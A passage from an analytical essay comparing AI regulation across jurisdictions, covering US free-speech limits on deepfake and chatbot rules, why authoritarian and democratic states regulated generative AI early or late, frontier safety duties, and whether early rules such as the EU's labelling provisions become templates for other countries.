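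Free-speech concerns can block regulation through politics as well as through the courts. Australia's government abandoned a misinformation bill in 2024 after sustained opposition, partly over free expression.

### Rules that pass

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 passed the House 409 to 2. It also restricts speech based on content, since it covers only intimate images, but Congress drafted it narrowly. Publishing a deepfake of an adult is a crime only if the person did not consent, the image is not a matter of public concern, and the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. A platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable if the image turns out to be lawful. If a court strikes down one part of the act, the rest stands.

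Earlier cases suggest that the criminal part is fairly safe from constitutional challenge. The supreme courts of Vermont and Minnesota have held that laws against sharing real intimate images survive strict scrutiny, because the harm to privacy is grave and the images add almost nothing to public debate. The duty to remove images within 48 hours is more vulnerable, since platforms rushing to comply may also delete lawful images.

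In 2024, South Korea raised the maximum sentence for making sexual deepfakes to seven years and made it a crime to buy, store or watch them, with up to three years in prison. But in 2010, its Constitutional Court struck down a general ban on spreading false information online. This contrast fits well with the view that free-speech protections slow democracies down, because South Korean courts, like American ones, distinguish between protecting a particular victim and protecting the public from falsehood.

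In May 2026 Minnesota became the first state to ban AI "nudification", the creation of realistic images that undress an identifiable person. The law prohibits website operators and software developers from letting users make such images, so it places a duty on the provider of the tool, as China's rules do. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) reports that the vote was 197 to 1.

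Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued in July to block Minnesota's law. Two days later, a discussion on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) suggested that Minnesota had a stronger case than California, whose laws restricted political speech. A trial judge refused to block the law in September, mainly because xAI had waited too long, but on 2 October the Eighth Circuit put it on hold while the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The order doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional, but it shows that even a law against sexual deepfakes that passed almost unanimously can be put on hold when it applies to the company that makes the tool.

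Labelling duties fall in between. China's 2025 labelling rules and the EU AI Act require companies to mark what their systems produce. California's similar AI Transparency Act, with a start date of 2 August 2026, requires large providers to embed hidden marks in AI-made images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. Unlike the label that Mendez rejected, which would have made comedians interrupt their jokes, the Act requires companies to state a fact about their own products.

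The closest thing to a test is a lawsuit over another California law, which requires AI companies to disclose what they trained their models on. A trial judge refused xAI's request to block the law, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In July 2026 the state defended the law as serving "an important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. By claiming only an important interest, rather than the compelling one that strict scrutiny would require, California is asking for the more lenient review that judges apply to factual commercial speech. If it wins, legislators will find it much easier to pass disclosure rules.

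### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

This view assumes that the First Amendment covers what a chatbot writes. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered that question in May 2025. A mother had sued Character.AI, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had talked to for months before killing himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the conversations. Conway let it invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, which ended the chance of an appeal.

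On 28 May 2026 a Munich court held that Google could be directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. It treated the summaries as Google's own content rather than a repetition of other websites. The ruling is preliminary, and Google has appealed. In America, treating a summary as the company's own statement would probably mean that Section 230 doesn't protect it, but would give the company a better claim that the summary is speech.

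If American courts come to share Conway's doubts, Congress will have more freedom to regulate chatbots than the hypothetical copy of the Interim Measures implies. It still couldn't dictate chatbots' political answers, since users have a right to hear views the government dislikes. But duties on accuracy, testing or the protection of minors would be easier to defend.

### Why the United States has no frontier safety statute

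The free-speech explanation is weakest for frontier safety rules. A duty to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or to secure the model against theft, regulates a company's conduct, not political opinion. Yet the United States has no federal statute imposing such duties, and relied on executive action in 2026. No court in China would have objected to these duties, but the country's early AI rules didn't impose them either.

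In September 2024, twelve days after signing the deepfake laws, Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 for reasons unrelated to free speech. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to test for catastrophic risks and be able to shut the models down. He objected that it selected models by size and ignored how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

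A requirement to publish a safety plan compels disclosure, so a developer could challenge it with the free-speech arguments that xAI is using against the law on training data. Such a challenge might weaken a frontier safety law after it passed, but it can't explain why Congress hasn't passed one.

Industry lobbying is an obvious alternative cause. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all opposed SB 1047. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind that state's frontier safety bill. This is stronger evidence that the industry lobbied than that its lobbying worked. SB 1047 passed both chambers despite the opposition, and only the governor stopped it, so lobbyists may need to persuade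 just one person with veto power. The industry is also divided, as Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

Fear of losing to China gives politicians a reason to agree with the lobbyists. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Vice President Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. A month later, in its advice to the government, OpenAI described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

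Abiri thinks this reasoning fails on its own terms because no lead lasts long enough to be worth the risk. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. Abiri may be right about policy, but a shrinking gap is also likely to make politicians more anxious. The same fear exists in Beijing, where it helped to soften the Interim Measures but didn't prevent them. Fear alone therefore can't be enough to stop a government from regulating AI. It probably obstructs regulation most where several people can each block a bill and need only one reason to do so.

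Many of those who oppose federal rules also want to override state ones. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, and its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 to 1. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in December. The Senate vote suggests that the China argument is weaker than its prominence implies, at least when state legislators, child-safety groups and musicians who want protection from voice clones are on the other side.

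President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a group at the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the effort depends on judges or on Congress. By September 2026 it had reached Minnesota, where the Justice Department sided with Musk's company against the nudification ban, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026), which cites Politico.

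The December order also drew on speech law, telling officials to look for state laws that make AI models alter truthful output, or that compel developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. A law requiring safety reports could fall into the second category. American officials can therefore make free-speech arguments against frontier safety rules that they oppose for economic reasons, so it is hard to tell from the lawsuits alone how much of the delay the Constitution causes.

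## Testing the three explanations against other countries

If a strong motive to control speech, a powerful executive or weak courts made China regulate generative AI early, other states with the same traits should have done so too. Most waited. Kazakhstan, Vietnam and Russia brought their AI laws into force in 2026, well after the EU, and the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have relied mainly on guidance.

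### Ten jurisdictions compared

The ratings below are coarse judgements. A government has a strong motive to control speech if it routinely punishes or blocks peaceful criticism. It has high power to bind companies if an agency or ministry can impose duties on them without waiting for an independent legislature to act. Courts protect speech strongly if a citizen or company could realistically get a speech rule annulled.

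| Jurisdiction | Motive to control speech | Power to bind companies quickly | Court protection of speech | First binding AI rule | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Strong | High | Weak | Labelling notice, January 2020; Deep Synthesis Provisions, January 2023 | Content |
| Kazakhstan | Strong | High | Weak | AI law, 18 January 2026 | Banned uses, risk levels, labels |
| Vietnam | Strong | High | Weak | AI law, 1 March 2026 | Risk levels, labels, some banned content |
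| Russia | Strong | High | Weak | Framework law, 1 September 2026 | Support for domestic models, with a check on values |
| United Arab Emirates | Strong | High | Weak | None nationwide; data rules in one Dubai free zone, 2023 | Data protection |
| Saudi Arabia | Strong | High | Weak | No AI statute by the end of 2025 | Guidance |
| Italy | Weak | High for personal data, otherwise low | Strong | Order against ChatGPT, 30 March 2023 | Data protection |
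| EU | Weak | Low | Strong | AI Act, 1 August 2024; duties on general-purpose models, 2 August 2025 | General statute, including labels and frontier safety |
| Japan | Weak | Moderate | Strong | AI promotion law, mid-2025 | Almost no duties on companies |
| South Korea | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | AI Basic Act, 22 January 2026 | Labels, frontier safety |

The six authoritarian states have the same ratings on all three traits, but their dates range from 2020 to never. Shared traits can't explain why China acted years before Russia, or why Saudi Arabia passed no AI statute. The three traits may still have been necessary for China to act, but something else must separate it from the other five.

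The table also weakens the premise that authoritarian states tend to regulate first. Of the six, only China had a nationwide binding rule for generative AI by the end of 2024. If half of all authoritarian states had such a rule by then, five states picked at random would all lack one only about 3 percent of the time (one in 32). The five without one were not picked at random, but the selection probably favours the premise, because Kazakhstan, Vietnam and Russia are on the list for having eventually passed AI laws.

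### Authoritarian states that waited until 2026

Kazakhstan's government has as much reason as any to fear what people can organise online. During the unrest of January 2022 it cut off the internet across most of the country for several days. Yet President Tokayev did not sign its AI law until 17 November 2025. The law bans several uses of AI, such as social scoring and reading people's emotions without their consent, and sorts other systems by risk. Anyone who distributes synthetic media must mark it in a machine-readable form and warn the audience. Chatbots do not have to pass a test of their political answers before launch.

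Vietnam's National Assembly put a chapter on AI into a law on the digital technology industry in June 2025, then replaced that chapter with a separate AI law on 10 December. Providers classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk and notify the science ministry of any they rate high or medium. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment, a check against set requirements, before use. Providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI and mark generated audio, images and video. Systems already in use when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 months in health care, education and finance. The law has a political content rule, a ban on using AI to make fake material that endangers national security, but it has nothing like China's question banks.

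Vietnam's censors also had little need for an AI law. The Cybersecurity Law of 2018 requires online services to remove anti-state material within 24 hours of an official request, whether a person or a machine wrote it. That covers most of what would worry a censor about public text. It does not cover private conversations with a chatbot, which the Interim Measures address, but in 2023 Vietnam had few large chatbot companies of its own to regulate.

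Russia is a harder case for the information-control explanation, because it had both censors and domestic chatbots. Since March 2022, Russians have faced up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false information" about the armed forces. Abbas and colleagues list Russia among a handful of countries that have revised their laws on online information three or more times. Sber and Yandex both offered chatbots in 2023. If countries that both censor information and produce AI regulate early, Russia should have acted soon after China, but its law took effect three years after China's Interim Measures.

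Slow institutions were not the reason. The government sent its bill to the State Duma, the lower house, on 25 June 2026 (Vedomosti, *Правительство внесло в Госдуму законопроект о поддержке развития ИИ*, 2026). The Duma gave it final approval 13 days later, on 8 July (State Duma, *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России*, 2026). The upper house approved it on 17 July, and Vladimir Putin had signed the law by 26 July.

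The delay came earlier, while ministries decided what they wanted. In June the government rewrote the bill, moving from strict regulation towards stimulating the industry, according to RT's *В России подготовили новую версию законопроекта об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Officials also dropped the idea of banning foreign models, CNews reported in *Российские власти передумали запрещать иностранные нейросети* (2026). China similarly softened its strict draft in 2023 because it wanted to catch up with American companies.

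The law applies to large foundation models, which it defines as programs with at least a billion parameters that can match or exceed people at intellectual tasks and serve as a base for other software. Sputnik's *俄国家杜马通过人工智能监管法案* (2026) describes two special categories. A "sovereign" model is developed and fully controlled by a Russian company and runs in Russian data centres. A "national" model also comes from a Russian company but may contain foreign open-source parts. Both need official confirmation that they comply with Russian law and traditional spiritual and moral values.

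The check on values is the closest thing to China's content test in any of the other nine jurisdictions, but it seems to work differently. Developers of sovereign and national models get state support, including access to government data for training, so the check looks like a condition for a benefit, whereas China's Interim Measures make a similar check a condition for serving the public. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026), the law's main aim is to give domestic AI priority, and it also declares that training Russian models on publicly available material doesn't infringe copyright.

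The law still lacks much of its detail. Vyacheslav Volodin, who chairs the Duma, called it a framework law, left the implementing rules to the government and promised that deputies would return to the main provisions before the end of 2026. Some provisions take effect only on 1 March 2027, as Izvestia noted in *Госдума приняла закон о регулировании ИИ-технологий* (2026).

### Authoritarian states that barely regulated

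The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has issued many documents about AI but very little binding law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts 32 Emirati provisions on general-purpose AI. Only two are binding, and both belong to the 2023 data protection rules of the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own commercial laws. The rest are ethics principles, strategies and guidance. The central bank's 2026 guidance to financial firms is formally optional, but a bank that ignored it would risk its licence.

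A government that owns its AI developers may not need to regulate them, since officials can presumably ask them directly to change a model's answers. In the United Arab Emirates, the Technology Innovation Institute, which built the Falcon models, is a state-funded research centre. G42, the country's leading AI company, is backed by a sovereign wealth fund and chaired by the national security adviser. These details come from The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries' AI advantage*, a 2024 reprint of Zhang's commentary on lenient regulation.

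Saudi Arabia looks similar. Its data and AI authority published guidelines on generative AI in January 2024. The main AI bill proposed in 2025 would let foreign governments and companies run data centres in the kingdom under their own countries' laws, and has little to do with content. The state can already police speech under a 2007 cybercrime law, which sets prison terms of up to five years for producing or sending online material that offends public order or religious values, whether or not a chatbot helped write it. The state's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, the company behind the leading Arabic chatbot.

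State ownership could also explain part of the Russian case, since the state controls Sber. China's leading chatbots come mostly from private companies such as Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, which the party has to direct through rules and pressure. But this explanation was proposed after looking at these cases, so they can't confirm it. It also doesn't fit Yandex, which is a private company.

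Singapore, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy, is another state whose government can act fast. Its 2019 law on online falsehoods lets ministers order corrections. By 1 July 2026, officials had used it in 92 cases and issued 146 correction directions, according to Abbas and colleagues. A 2024 amendment to its election law bans online election advertising that contains realistic fakes of candidates, which is close to what California attempted. For AI models, however, the government has chosen to publish voluntary testing tools and frameworks, although it has the power to impose a Chinese-style filing system.

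Some governments also fail to pass the rules they want. In 2025 Iran's parliament agreed to fast-track a government bill against false news online. The bill would have set criminal penalties and required platforms to check facts and label or remove posts. The government withdrew it on 30 July.

None of this shows that authoritarian rule makes a country bad at AI policy. The political scientist Fernando Filgueiras compared 30 developing countries and found that the authoritarian ones achieved better results in developing AI. But developing AI is different from regulating it early, and leaving companies alone may even help development.

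### Democracies that moved early, late or lightly

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first regulator in a Western democracy to restrict ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023, 12 days before the CAC published its draft of the Interim Measures, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models, that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that nothing kept children under 13 from using it. The authority's president signed the order alone under an urgency procedure. OpenAI cut off access in Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding a clearer privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

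So within a month, a single official in a democracy had obtained several protections that also appear in the Interim Measures. The Garante could do this because the EU's data protection regulation already gave it the power, just as a 1991 statute let the American FCC rule quickly on cloned voices. The order bound one company, and the Garante could not have dictated how ChatGPT discussed Italian politics.

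The EU legislated slowly, which affected what the AI Act contains. The Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by intended purpose, such as hiring or credit scoring, so a model with no particular purpose barely fitted. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate, proposed that general-purpose systems should not fall under the act merely for being general. By 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, the governments had reversed that approach and agreed to extend the rules for high-risk uses to general-purpose systems, leaving the details to a later act. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for separate duties on "foundation models", including a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

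In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, worried about their own AI companies, proposed replacing the binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act with codes of conduct. Together they had nearly half of the EU's population and needed only one more government to block the law, but none joined them. The deal reached in December 2023 required some documentation for every general-purpose model. It also required testing, incident reporting and security measures for models with systemic risk, which the act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. If the EU had moved faster, it would probably have passed a law in 2022 that barely covered chatbots. The argument was mostly about industry and hardly at all about speech protections.

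South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, three weeks after the president tried to impose martial law. The act took effect on 22 January 2026, four days after Kazakhstan's. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI, label what it generates and make realistic fakes recognisable. Developers of the largest models must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

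Japan's law is the lightest of the four. The cabinet sent it to parliament on 28 February 2025, and it passed 89 days later, although the governing coalition had no majority in the lower house. It sets up a national AI plan, lets the government investigate harmful cases and advise companies, and calls for companies to cooperate, but it has no penalties. Japanese ministries may have more influence than their formal powers suggest, though. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", and the government's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI requires suppliers to test their systems before release and after major updates.

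The Japanese and Russian cases suggest a simpler explanation for speed. Japan is a democracy that had a minority government and Russia is an autocracy, yet both legislatures passed AI laws within about three months. Both laws mostly promote the industry. A law that imposes few requirements has few opponents, so it may pass quickly almost anywhere.

Many democracies started regulating AI early but did not finish. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) picks five "early movers" in AI regulation: the EU, the United States, Canada, China and Brazil. Four of the five are democracies, but only the Chinese and EU rules are in force. President Trump revoked the American order. Canada's bill, introduced in June 2022, died when parliament's session ended in January 2025. Brazil's has been before its congress since 2023. The study set out to cover binding rules but also included drafts, which helps separate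 the wish to regulate from the ability to complete a law. The democracies on the list wanted to regulate about as early as China did.

### What the two datasets add

Ten jurisdictions are too few for statistical analysis. Two datasets cover more, though neither was built to answer this question. Abbas and colleagues at the National University of Singapore collected 409 laws, policies and drafts on online information. In their collection, governments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific acted first, and by 2016 the African group had the highest share of states with at least one such instrument. Western countries had few such instruments until then but caught up quickly afterwards.

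A regional average doesn't show which governments acted, so it can't confirm that authoritarian states regulated first. Africa and the Asia-Pacific contain many authoritarian states, but also democracies such as Ghana, Japan and South Korea. Most of the early laws created broad offences of spreading false news, aimed at the person who wrote or shared it. Such an offence requires no testing standard and no regulator who understands algorithms.

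The study also gives each instrument a power score from 0 to 20, which depends largely on what the authorities may do. The power to order a correction adds 1 point, removal 2, fines 3 and imprisonment 5. Instruments average 12.0 in the Asia-Pacific and 10.3 in Africa, compared with 6.5 in Western Europe and similar countries. The study then correlates the score with measures of how well countries are governed. A correlation (r) runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation the two measures have in common.

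| Measure compared with the power score | r | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.03 | Less than 0.1% |
| Rule of law | −0.26 | About 7% |
| Rule of law, using each country's highest score | −0.19 | About 4% |
| Freedom House score, using each country's highest score | −0.35 | About 12% |

Governments tend to have somewhat broader powers in countries with weaker rule of law or lower Freedom House scores. This fits the view that speech protections restrain governments, but only loosely, because other factors account for most of the variation. The figure for government effectiveness counts against the idea that well-run states write tougher rules. It doesn't count against the version of the capacity argument that fits China best, which concerns how much power the law delegates to an agency, because a state with poor public services can still give its internet regulator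 broad powers.

These correlations cover laws on misinformation, most of which never mention AI. Only about 4 percent of the binding instruments, or roughly 11, contain labelling or similar rules on the origin of content. The dataset also leaves out American states, and the score measures the breadth of powers, not their timing. The score would probably be higher for an old penal-code article that punishes spreading rumours with prison than for the Interim Measures, which have few penalties of their own but regulate much more of how companies build their products.

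Schwab and colleagues read the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, and extracted 382 provisions on general-purpose AI. They looked for duties to assess large-scale risks, evaluate models, avoid or detect banned uses, and report serious incidents. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law that is in force. The EU has 26 and Brazil 18, which together is more than half of the 85. About half of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision.

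Because the sample leaves out China, Russia, Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and the United States, it can't show whether authoritarian states regulate sooner. It does show how much democracies differ. Britain has 44 provisions, but none of the binding ones imposes a duty on developers of general-purpose models. South Africa has no provisions and withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026. Kenya and Nigeria have small AI industries and have drafted some of the most demanding duties on providers, but neither country has passed them. So a government doesn't need a large domestic industry to want strict rules, though it may need one before anyone works to pass them.

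The method also contributes to the EU's lead in this count. The researchers acknowledge that they built their categories partly from the AI Act, and a law will tend to look most complete when measured against categories drawn from it.

### Content rules

The information-control explanation accounts for the substance of authoritarian governments' content rules but very little of their timing. China tests chatbots' political answers before launch, Russia checks its favoured models against official values, and Vietnam bans AI fakes that endanger national security. No democracy in the table has comparable rules. The democracies' content rules mostly require labels, regardless of the content's politics.

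The speech-protection explanation can explain why South Korea, Japan, Italy and the EU have no list of forbidden political answers, and why an American copy of China's Interim Measures would fail in court. It can't explain delay in general. Speech protections didn't stop South Korea and the EU from requiring labels on AI output, or Italy from restricting ChatGPT before China had a draft, and the long arguments in Brussels were about the burden on companies. A lack of strong courts doesn't produce early rules either, since the Gulf states did not regulate first.

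Capacity matters mainly after a government has decided what it wants. Russia's law took 68 days from submission to taking effect, about half as long as China's Interim Measures took from draft to legal force. But the Russian government, which could pass a law in two weeks, went years without proposing one. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could probably act just as fast but haven't tried.

China therefore regulated early because of a combination of conditions that none of the other five countries shared in 2023. Its leaders feared uncontrolled speech, and dozens of mostly private companies were about to offer chatbots to a very large public. The CAC already had a register of algorithms it could extend, and because foreign chatbots were blocked, the political risk came from domestic ones. Each condition sounds plausible, and together they fit the facts. However, they fit so well partly because only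 China meets them all, which leaves no second case to test the explanation against.

For the same reason, China's timing is a poor guide to what other authoritarian governments will do. After China regulated generative AI in 2023, Vietnam, Russia and Saudi Arabia did not follow within a year or so. Kazakhstan and Vietnam did eventually legislate, whichever foreign laws they drew on, but at about the same time as South Korea.

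### Frontier safety rules

None of the three explanations explains frontier safety rules well. The EU was the first to bind developers of the most capable models, although it has the most veto points of any jurisdiction in the table, which the capacity explanation would have predicted would slow it down. A censor has no special reason to require tests for bioweapons knowledge, so the information-control explanation doesn't predict which states would require them. Speech protections don't prevent such tests, and they don't explain why Japan, Britain and Canada, which protect speech about as well as the EU does, have not required them.

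Schwab and colleagues state in their abstract that no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. Their detailed findings, however, also count Article 30 of South Korea's act among the binding provisions that reach developers. The difference is probably because Article 30 asks companies to make an effort to obtain certification. South Korea's separate duty to manage the risks of very large models is firmer. The EU and South Korean rules both come from jurisdictions with elected legislatures, as does California's SB 53.

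Authoritarian states have written about the same dangers, but mostly in non-binding text. Nearly three quarters of the provisions in the sample that prohibit forms of loss of control come from the UAE, for example in ethics principles against AI that hurts or deceives people on its own initiative. Almost none of these provisions are enforceable. That might not matter much where the government owns the developer, but outsiders have no way to check whether the developer complies.

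How much a country gives up by regulating may explain more than its regime type. South Korea's duty starts at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's figure, and covers only models that are also state of the art and pose a serious risk. Schwab and colleagues chose twenty jurisdictions, including South Korea, because by published estimates no company based there had trained a model above 10²⁶ operations by 30 July 2026. If those estimates are right, South Korea's rule applied to no South Korean company when it took effect. A legislature gives up little by regulating other countries' companies. The US federal government and the Chinese government would be regulating their own, and neither has passed a frontier safety statute.

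This account has exceptions. Japan, Britain and Canada also had no company above the threshold and could have passed such a rule just as easily. California hosts most of the leading American developers and legislated anyway, though only after its governor had vetoed a stricter bill. Having no domestic company to regulate may make a frontier safety rule possible without making it likely. Unlike Britain, the EU and South Korea already had a general AI bill moving through the legislature when chatbots became a public issue, so legislators could add frontier safety rules to it. Canada also had such a bill, but it never passed.

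### Data that would settle the rest

The missing dataset would cover every country, as well as states and provinces that can legislate. For each, it would record when a binding rule first applied to generative AI, the date of the first official draft, and whether the rule concerned content, frontier safety or something else. It would also record how many companies offered chatbots to the public, how many of them the state controlled, whether older speech law already covered chatbot output, and which bodies had to agree to a new rule.

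Researchers could then use survival analysis, a method from medicine that estimates how long something takes to happen and can include cases where it hasn't happened yet. Most countries have no AI law, and a study of existing laws leaves them out, along with most of the evidence about authoritarian states that did nothing. Estimating the time before and after a draft separately would show whether motive affects the first period and veto points the second, as the ten jurisdictions suggest.

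The three explanations can be told apart only in countries that have some of the relevant traits but not others. India is the most useful example, because its executive can rewrite platform rules without a vote, but its courts do strike them down. In 2026 the government changed those rules again, this time for AI-generated material, and a challenge to the new version would directly test the role of courts. Singapore has a strong executive without an urgent fear of protest. Authoritarian states with many private AI companies would be even more useful, but apart from China there are hardly any.

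Russia may provide evidence sooner. Its government still has to write the rules for confirming that a model fits traditional values. If those rules require every public chatbot to pass tests with question banks and pass rates, the case that information control is a general cause of content rules will be much stronger, and Russia's delay will seem to result from having few companies to regulate. If the check remains a formality for companies that want state data, China will still be the only country that has built such a system.

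## The view that early rules become templates

Governments that wrote AI laws after 2023 could read China's rules before they started, and from 2024 they could read the EU's too. Some people expect the states that regulate first to gain lasting influence because other governments and international bodies will use their rules as templates.

### The case for a first-mover advantage

A ministry that has to write an AI law from scratch needs definitions, a list of risks, a way to test for them and staff who understand the subject. Borrowing all this takes much less work than inventing it. Once a dozen countries have borrowed from the same text, their negotiators share its vocabulary, and an agreement written in other terms would force each of them to change its law. The state that wrote the original also has the most experienced officials, so it can send experts to committees and train other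 countries' regulators.

Early rules on computer crime became a template. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened the Budapest Convention on cybercrime for signature in 2001. It then trained police, prosecutors and judges around the world, and many countries, including some that never joined the convention, wrote its offences into their own law.

In AI, the EU has supplied at least one widely used term. Schwab and colleagues trace "general-purpose AI", as a regulatory concept, to the AI Act. They found that 16 of the 20 jurisdictions they studied have provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. However, three quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. The definitions are mostly in guidance and strategies, where they matter least. The EU's terms may therefore be spreading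 much faster than its legal duties.

### How rules cross borders

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the best-known mechanism by which one jurisdiction's rules spread the "Brussels effect". Companies that want to sell in the EU must follow its rules, and many then follow them everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making several. Bradford calls this the de facto effect. The de jure effect comes later, when those companies ask their own governments to adopt similar rules so that local competitors have the same costs. Bradford lists five conditions for the effect: a large market, a regulator able to enforce its rules, strict rules, customers who cannot easily move elsewhere, and a product that companies cannot cheaply vary by market.

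China meets the first four quite well, but the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not offer them in mainland China, so the Interim Measures give those companies no reason to change anything. The main foreign firms under pressure are those that sell devices or software in China, such as Apple.

A country can also spread its approach by building other countries' infrastructure. In their 2021 article on the "Beijing effect", Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz argue that Chinese companies influence how other states govern data by supplying their cables, data centres and online services. Governments in poorer countries often want the equipment, and also admire the Chinese idea that a state should control the data within its borders, so Erie and Streinz reject the idea that Beijing exports authoritarianism to passive customers.

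Chinese AI models could have a similar influence. A foreign company that builds on DeepSeek's R1 gets some of China's content restrictions with it, whatever the law in its own country requires. But the company can remove them. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer the questions the original avoided.

It isn't clear that China's customers are mainly authoritarian. Unver and Ertan (2022) tested this in *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* with three datasets on the AI trade. They found that the buyer's regime type did not explain Chinese exports, though it helped explain American ones, and that more countries imported surveillance and policing products from the United States than from China. The study predates the chatbot boom, but it suggests that if rules spread with Chinese technology, they will reach democracies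 too.

Governments may also imitate a law they admire, with no company or supplier involved. Technical standards can spread rules less visibly. Under a World Trade Organization agreement, members that write technical regulations must generally base them on international standards where suitable ones exist. A testing method that becomes an international standard can therefore enter a country's law even if its legislators don't know who developed it.

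### Splitting compliance by market

Suppose following a strict country's rules costs a company $3 million a year in each market, and maintaining a separate, looser version for a lenient market costs $10 million. The company saves money by following the strict rules everywhere. If the separate version costs only $1 million, the company will follow the strict rules only where it must.

Schwab and colleagues describe Christoph's argument that AI is closer to the second case. To comply with the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that collect, process and store personal data, and then had little reason to keep weaker systems for other countries. With AI, the model is the expensive part, and it can be the same everywhere. The differences between countries are mostly in paperwork, such as risk assessments and disclosures, so a provider can give European customers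 full documentation and everyone else the minimum.

Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because safety requirements may eventually force developers to change the model itself. Iradukunda argues that this is already happening. The safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to models rather than to the products built on them. Customising a model for each market would be expensive, so the code becomes the worldwide baseline for companies that sign it.

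Both arguments seem right about different rules. Content rules are the easiest to confine to one market, since a company can apply filters on its Chinese website alone. Some companies even use a different model in China. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman said that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold there. A frontier safety rule is harder to confine, because a developer that has tested a model for bioweapons knowledge before releasing it in Europe has already done the work for every other market. This favours the EU over China as a source of templates, since China's early rules mostly govern content.

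It also matters whether a government is willing to enforce its rules on foreign companies. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose criticism Schwab and colleagues also discuss, argues that rules like the GDPR reached abroad while few politicians were paying attention, and that politicians now pay more attention to AI.

### Labels in China, Vietnam and the EU

Two governments that both require labels on AI-made images may have copied each other, copied a third source, or separately reached an obvious idea. Unnecessary details that their rules share can help tell these apart, because governments are unlikely to arrive at the same ones separately. Vietnam is a useful test because it is a one-party state on China's border that legislated after both China and the EU. The table compares the transparency article in Vietnam's law with the matching rules elsewhere.

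| Subject | China, labelling measures of 2025 and Deep Synthesis Provisions | Vietnam, AI law of 2025, Article 11 | EU AI Act, Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | Provider records in the metadata that AI made the content, with its own name or code and an item number | Provider marks audio, images and video in a machine-readable format | Provider marks audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format |
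| Visible label | Provider labels content that might mislead the public | Deployer labels realistic imitations of people or events | Deployer discloses deepfakes |
| Chatbots | Provider labels text from a chatbot that imitates a person | Provider ensures that people know they are dealing with AI | Provider ensures that people know they are dealing with AI |
| Films and art | No special rule | Label must not obstruct display or enjoyment of the work | Disclosure must not hamper display or enjoyment of the work |
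| Social networks | Must look for hidden marks and tell readers | No duty in this article | No duty in this article |

All three laws require a mark that software can read and a notice that people can see. But Vietnam's article follows the EU's more closely than their shared purpose requires. Both divide the work between the "provider", who builds the system, and the "deployer", who uses it, while China's measures mainly divide it between AI providers and the networks that carry the content. Both also have nearly the same sentence about films and art. Drafters working separately would probably not have chosen such similar words, even if both had thought of protecting films.

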